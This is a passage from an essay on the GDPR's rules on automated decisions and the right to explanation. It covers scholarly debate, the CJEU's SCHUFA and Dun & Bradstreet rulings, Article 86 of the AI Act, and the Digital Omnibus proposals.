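The answers to these questions differ for different parts of a loan application. An applicant cannot add three years to her time in a job, and she can avoid missing payments only by paying, which is what the bank wants. But she can change her balance on the day she applies with a short-term loan from a relative. A bank that fears gaming could disclose the first two factors and withhold the third, or replace the single-day balance with an average over the year. Cofone and Strandburg point out that decision-makers often have this second option and may prefer secrecy because it suits their private interests. They mention a group of American insurers that successfully resisted a consumer organisation's request for their scoring models by claiming trade secrets and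 the public interest.

This reply is weaker against the tax example than against credit scoring. A person can often easily change what she writes on a tax return, and if the change hides income from an auditor, the tax authority makes a worse decision. So Zarsky's argument supports some secrecy in law enforcement, but it is a weak reason for a bank to withhold everything.

Cofone and Strandburg also argue that complexity makes gaming harder, because a person cannot easily work out which changes would help her. They are right, but this is a problem for supporters of disclosure. If a model is too complex for an applicant to manipulate, a description of it is probably also too complex to help her contest a refusal. A counterfactual explanation would help her contest it, but would also make some gaming possible again.

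### A different doubt about explanations

Edwards and Veale (2017) published their own reasons for scepticism about a right to explanation in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, three months before Zarsky posted his article. They feared that the search for such a right was at best a distraction and at worst encouraged a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information but are no better able to protect themselves. Most applicants have little time or expertise, and few will pursue a bank over one refusal.

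Zarsky worried mainly about the drawbacks of the rules, while Edwards and Veale doubted how much explanations would help people. The two criticisms are compatible but suggest different remedies. Edwards and Veale looked for remedies elsewhere in the GDPR: the rights to have data erased or transferred to another company, the duty to build privacy into a system's design, certification, and data protection impact assessments, which require a controller to examine a system's risks before using it.

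Some of these tools also have the problem Zarsky describes. Kesa and Kerikmäe consider what happens when a person asks a company to erase her data after the company has trained a model on it. Deleting her record is simple, but tracing what the model learned from it may be burdensome or even impossible. If the right to erasure extends to the model, the company may have to retrain it; otherwise, the model stays the same. Impact assessments are more promising because they do not depend on an applicant who understands the system and has the patience to complain.

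Impact assessments do not replace explanations, because an applicant cannot learn from an assessment made before launch whether the bank recorded her payments correctly. Mike (2026) argues that explainable AI is legally necessary for a disclosure to help someone contest a decision, but insufficient without impact assessments and genuine human oversight. On that view, a bank has to pay for all three, which makes compliance more expensive than if an explanation were enough.

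## What courts and lawmakers have decided since

### The authorities' guidelines

Europe's data protection authorities adopted guidelines on automated decisions in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the same authorities enforce the GDPR, so companies had good reason to follow them.

The authorities kept their draft's reading of "solely", under which token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22. An employer is still making solely automated decisions if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. A reviewer should also consider all the relevant data, so a manager who approves every ranking without reading it does not count as a genuine reviewer.

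The authorities also read Article 22 as a ban with exceptions. They argued that Recital 71 would not need to say when such decisions "should be allowed" if controllers were generally free to make them. They interpreted the contract exception narrowly, saying that automation is not "necessary" if the controller has another effective method that intrudes less on privacy. But they accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to draw up a shortlist.

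Their position on explanations was less consistent. They wanted controllers to give enough information for a person to understand the reasons for a decision. Yet they also thought Article 15 covers the envisaged consequences of the processing but not an explanation of a particular decision, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had argued. They suggested that controllers disclose the factors they use and the general weight of each, which is more than Wachter and colleagues thought the law required.

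### When a credit score is itself a decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, a case about SCHUFA, the credit agency that had won in Germany's highest civil court in 2014. According to the judgment, a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her what her score was and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she took the commissioner to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

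SCHUFA's last point could have defeated her claim. If SCHUFA makes no decision, Article 22 does not apply to it and it does not have to explain its logic to anyone. The bank does make a decision, but it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. Each company could then refer the applicant to the other without having to explain anything.

The CJEU set out three conditions for Article 22(1) to apply, and found that SCHUFA's scoring met all of them:

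- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word. The Court read it broadly, partly because Recital 71 includes "a measure", and held that it can cover the calculation of a credit score.
- **The decision must be solely automated.** SCHUFA's software produced the score, and everyone agreed that this was profiling.
- **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan to a consumer whose score is too low.

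A credit score is therefore itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. The Court kept the meaning of "solely" but applied it to an earlier step, the calculation of the score, where no human was involved. On the narrow reading, a company could avoid Article 22 by having an employee take the last step. That no longer protects a credit agency whose customers follow its scores. The result is close to what the European Parliament wanted in 2013, when it proposed the words "solely or predominantly".

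The Court did not define "strongly". The ruling clearly applies if a bank refuses 980 of every 1,000 applicants with a low score. If it refuses 600 of them because its staff give real weight to other evidence, a credit agency could argue that its score is only one factor. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German website on constitutional law, pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of the Wiesbaden court's factual finding about what banks do. A different finding could lead to a different result.

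It is also unclear how far the ruling covers a bank that calculates its own scores and has an employee make the final decision. The judges were worried about a gap in protection when three parties are involved, which doesn't arise if the bank itself knows how it calculated the score. For such a bank, the authorities' test of meaningful human involvement still matters.

The Court settled that Article 22 is a ban rather than a right that each person has to invoke. It held that the first paragraph "lays down a prohibition in principle", which applies even if nobody complains. Most scholars already took this view, but Thouvenin and colleagues had argued against it a year earlier.

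The ban was potentially more serious for SCHUFA than any duty to explain, because the company now needed one of the three exceptions to produce scores of this kind at all. The Wiesbaden court thought only one provision of German law might authorise the scoring, and it seriously doubted that this provision was valid, since the provision regulates the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but added that SCHUFA would automatically breach the ban if the provision was incompatible with EU law.

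### The refused phone contract

The CJEU ruled on explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency claimed that a trade secret excused it, but it lost in October 2019. By then it had told her little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It disclosed nothing further, but the city council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the order, found that it had done enough.

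The information also seemed to be wrong. According to what the agency sent CK, her credit standing was very good, although the operator had refused her because of the opposite assessment. When she challenged the city council's refusal to enforce the order, the Vienna court asked an expert what she would need. The expert listed:

- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
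- the value the agency gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

To let her check all this, the agency would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU agreed that CK was entitled to an explanation but did not adopt the expert's list. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives a person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it reached about her. In the terms of the scholarly dispute, this right covers both system-level and decision-level explanations. The judges reasoned mainly from the purpose of the provision, arguing that a person cannot use her rights under Article 22(3) effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. They also relied on Recital 71 to interpret Article 15.

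The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. General information about credit scoring would not have been enough for CK. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why its real assessment differed from the favourable one it had sent her.

The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The Court held that a company cannot meet this requirement by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, since most people could not use either. A company also cannot refuse to explain a decision because its system is too complicated. The person must at least be able to understand which of her data the company used.

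The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. National courts do not have to adopt this suggestion, however, and an applicant who suspects discrimination could argue that she needs to know more to contest the refusal.

An explanation in plain language is difficult to verify, a problem the expert's list was meant to avoid, because an outside specialist can recalculate a score from a formula but not from a summary. The Court partly dealt with this by pointing to CK's separate right of access to her personal data, including the credit profile the agency had actually created. She can check the data for mistakes, but this does not prove that the agency described its method truthfully.

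Trade secrets do not automatically override the right. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance. This undermines the German ruling of 2014, which protected SCHUFA's formula because the legislature had wanted to protect it. The authority or court may still let a credit agency keep its weights secret in a particular case.

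### How the 2017 readings fared

| Question | Positions in 2017 | What the Court held |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a right to have an individual decision explained? | Goodman and Flaxman said yes; Wachter and colleagues said no | Yes, if the decision falls under Article 22(1) |
| Which provision contains it? | Selbst and Powles pointed to Articles 13 to 15 | Article 15(1)(h) |
| Can Recital 71 support it? | Wachter and colleagues thought it a weak basis; Selbst and Powles used it as support | Yes, as an aid to interpreting Article 15 |
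| What makes information "meaningful"? | For Selbst and Powles, whether it helps a person exercise her rights | Largely the same test |
| Must the controller disclose the weights? | Selbst and Powles doubted that a list of factors alone explains much | Not settled |
| Do trade secrets limit disclosure? | Wachter and colleagues thought they might; Selbst and Powles gave them less weight | Sometimes, case by case |

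Selbst and Powles came closest to the Court's reasoning. Like them, the Court compared the language versions and noted that some refer to "useful" information, and it linked Article 15 to the right to contest a decision. It did not take up their technical argument that a complete account of a deterministic system also explains each of its results. In practice, the Court's requirement of a concise explanation makes that argument less important, because a complete account of most systems would be too long.

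Goodman and Flaxman were right about the result, although CK won on different provisions from those they relied on in later versions of their paper. The Court said that the right of access "forms a whole" with the duties in Articles 13 and 14, but CK's case concerned a decision the agency had already made. It remains unclear how much a bank must tell an applicant before it assesses her.

The Court rejected the main argument of Wachter and colleagues, that Article 15 does not cover individual decisions, but they were right on some other points. The Court has not found a right to explanation in Article 22(3). In the SCHUFA case, it read Recital 71 into the safeguards that a national law must contain, but its list of minimum rights left out explanation and included only human intervention, expressing one's view and challenging the decision. The GDPR also does not entitle everyone to the full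 algorithm. Two of the colleagues later proposed a kind of explanation with Chris Russell, and the Court gave that kind as an example.

### The right to explanation in the AI Act

In 2024, EU legislators created a separate right to explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as one that assesses creditworthiness or selects job applicants. Systems for critical infrastructure are excluded. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person subject to it considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain clearly to that person what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

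Article 86 of the AI Act does not contain the word "solely", so a bank whose staff genuinely weigh a score against other evidence would owe an explanation under it even if Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it mostly fills gaps that the GDPR leaves. It also covers only AI systems. If an employee of the invented bank chose the numbers 50 and 40 herself, the formula would probably not count as one, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

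Under the original Act, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's sections on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The Council gave the amended AI rules final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the later deadlines have been in force since July (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

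The Commission's draft did not propose postponing Article 86. On that approach, the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026, but the section that defines high-risk systems does not yet apply. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until it does, so nobody can invoke the right. A loan applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. Until a court settles the question, she is safer relying on the GDPR if the decision was solely automated.

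### The proposal to reword Article 22

The Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new Article 22 would replace the opening right "not to be subject to" a decision with a statement that a controller may make a significant decision by solely automated means only under one of the three existing exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

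The change of form may matter less than EDRi feared, since a rule that permits automated decisions "only" in three cases still forbids them in all others. The change to the contract exception is more substantial, because a controller could rely on the exception even if a human could make the decision instead. Under the authorities' narrow reading, a bank that could afford to have its staff assess every application may struggle to show that automation is necessary. The Commission's wording would remove that obstacle and much of the extra staff time that Article 22 might otherwise require. An applicant could still ask for a human review after a refusal.

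The member states seemed reluctant to change the structure of Article 22. EDRi reported in its March 2026 *Assessment of the first draft* that the Council's first compromise text appeared to drop those changes. But the Council's presidency issued a revised text in May, so what the member states agreed in October may differ. Even if they left Article 22 alone, the Commission's wording could return in negotiations with the European Parliament.

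Those negotiations cannot start until Parliament has its own position. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl (2026) expects in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament will settle its position in February 2027. As of December 2026, the 2016 wording therefore still applies.

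The Court based the right to explanation on the right of access in Article 15, so changes to that article could affect explanations more than changes to Article 22 would. Cornelißen reports that the Council wants to make it easier for companies to refuse access requests that are unfounded or excessive. Rijo reports that the Council also strengthened the protection of trade secrets before the October vote. Germany still considered it too weak and voted against the text.

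### Irrelevance and inefficiency in practice

In the first years after 2018, Zarsky's prediction of irrelevance looked plausible for Article 22. SCHUFA could claim that it made no decisions, and its regulator did not intervene. The rulings of 2023 and 2025 make it much harder to call the article legally irrelevant, because they affect the basic business of credit agencies.

Its practical effect is less certain. OQ complained in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the CJEU's ruling. CK, whose case concerned a contract worth 10 euros a month, had a final court order in her favour from October 2019 and was still trying to get it enforced in February 2025. Few applicants would persist that long, which supports Edwards and Veale's doubts about relying on individuals. Still, the two rulings also benefit people who don't go to court. Turki (2026), on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*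 page, mentions Uber drivers who used GDPR access requests to defend their rights as workers.

There is little evidence that Article 22 has made data analysis worse. Neither judgment describes a company that replaced an accurate model with a simpler one or hired staff to review its decisions. This is only weak evidence that the rule did no harm, because both disputes were about disclosure and the judges had no reason to investigate such effects. But the 2025 ruling makes the switch to simpler models that Zarsky feared less likely, since a company may be able to comply by providing a counterfactual explanation and keep a complex model.

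Economists have found clearer effects for the GDPR as a whole. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from a large cloud computing provider to compare European companies with similar American ones. They estimated that the GDPR led the European companies to store 26% less data and do 15% less data processing. This supports Zarsky's broader prediction that the law would change how companies analyse data. It is almost no evidence about the effect of Article 22, because that article does not limit how much data a company stores. The GDPR's other rules are a more likely cause.

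Processing less data does not necessarily make analysis worse. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, used data from an intermediary that works with many online travel agencies and travel search sites. The intermediary observed 12.5% fewer consumers once the GDPR required their consent. It could track the remaining consumers for longer, and they were worth more to advertisers, which made up for part of the loss.

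The Council's version of the Digital Omnibus would expressly allow companies to develop AI with personal data on the basis of their legitimate interests, without asking for consent. But Cornelißen points out that many AI developers already rely on that basis, although lawyers dispute whether they may. For these developers, the GDPR has been more a source of legal risk than a barrier. According to Turki, the Commission also proposed the package without first carrying out a comprehensive impact assessment, so the proposal is better evidence of the Commission's views on how much the GDPR held analysts back than of how much it did.
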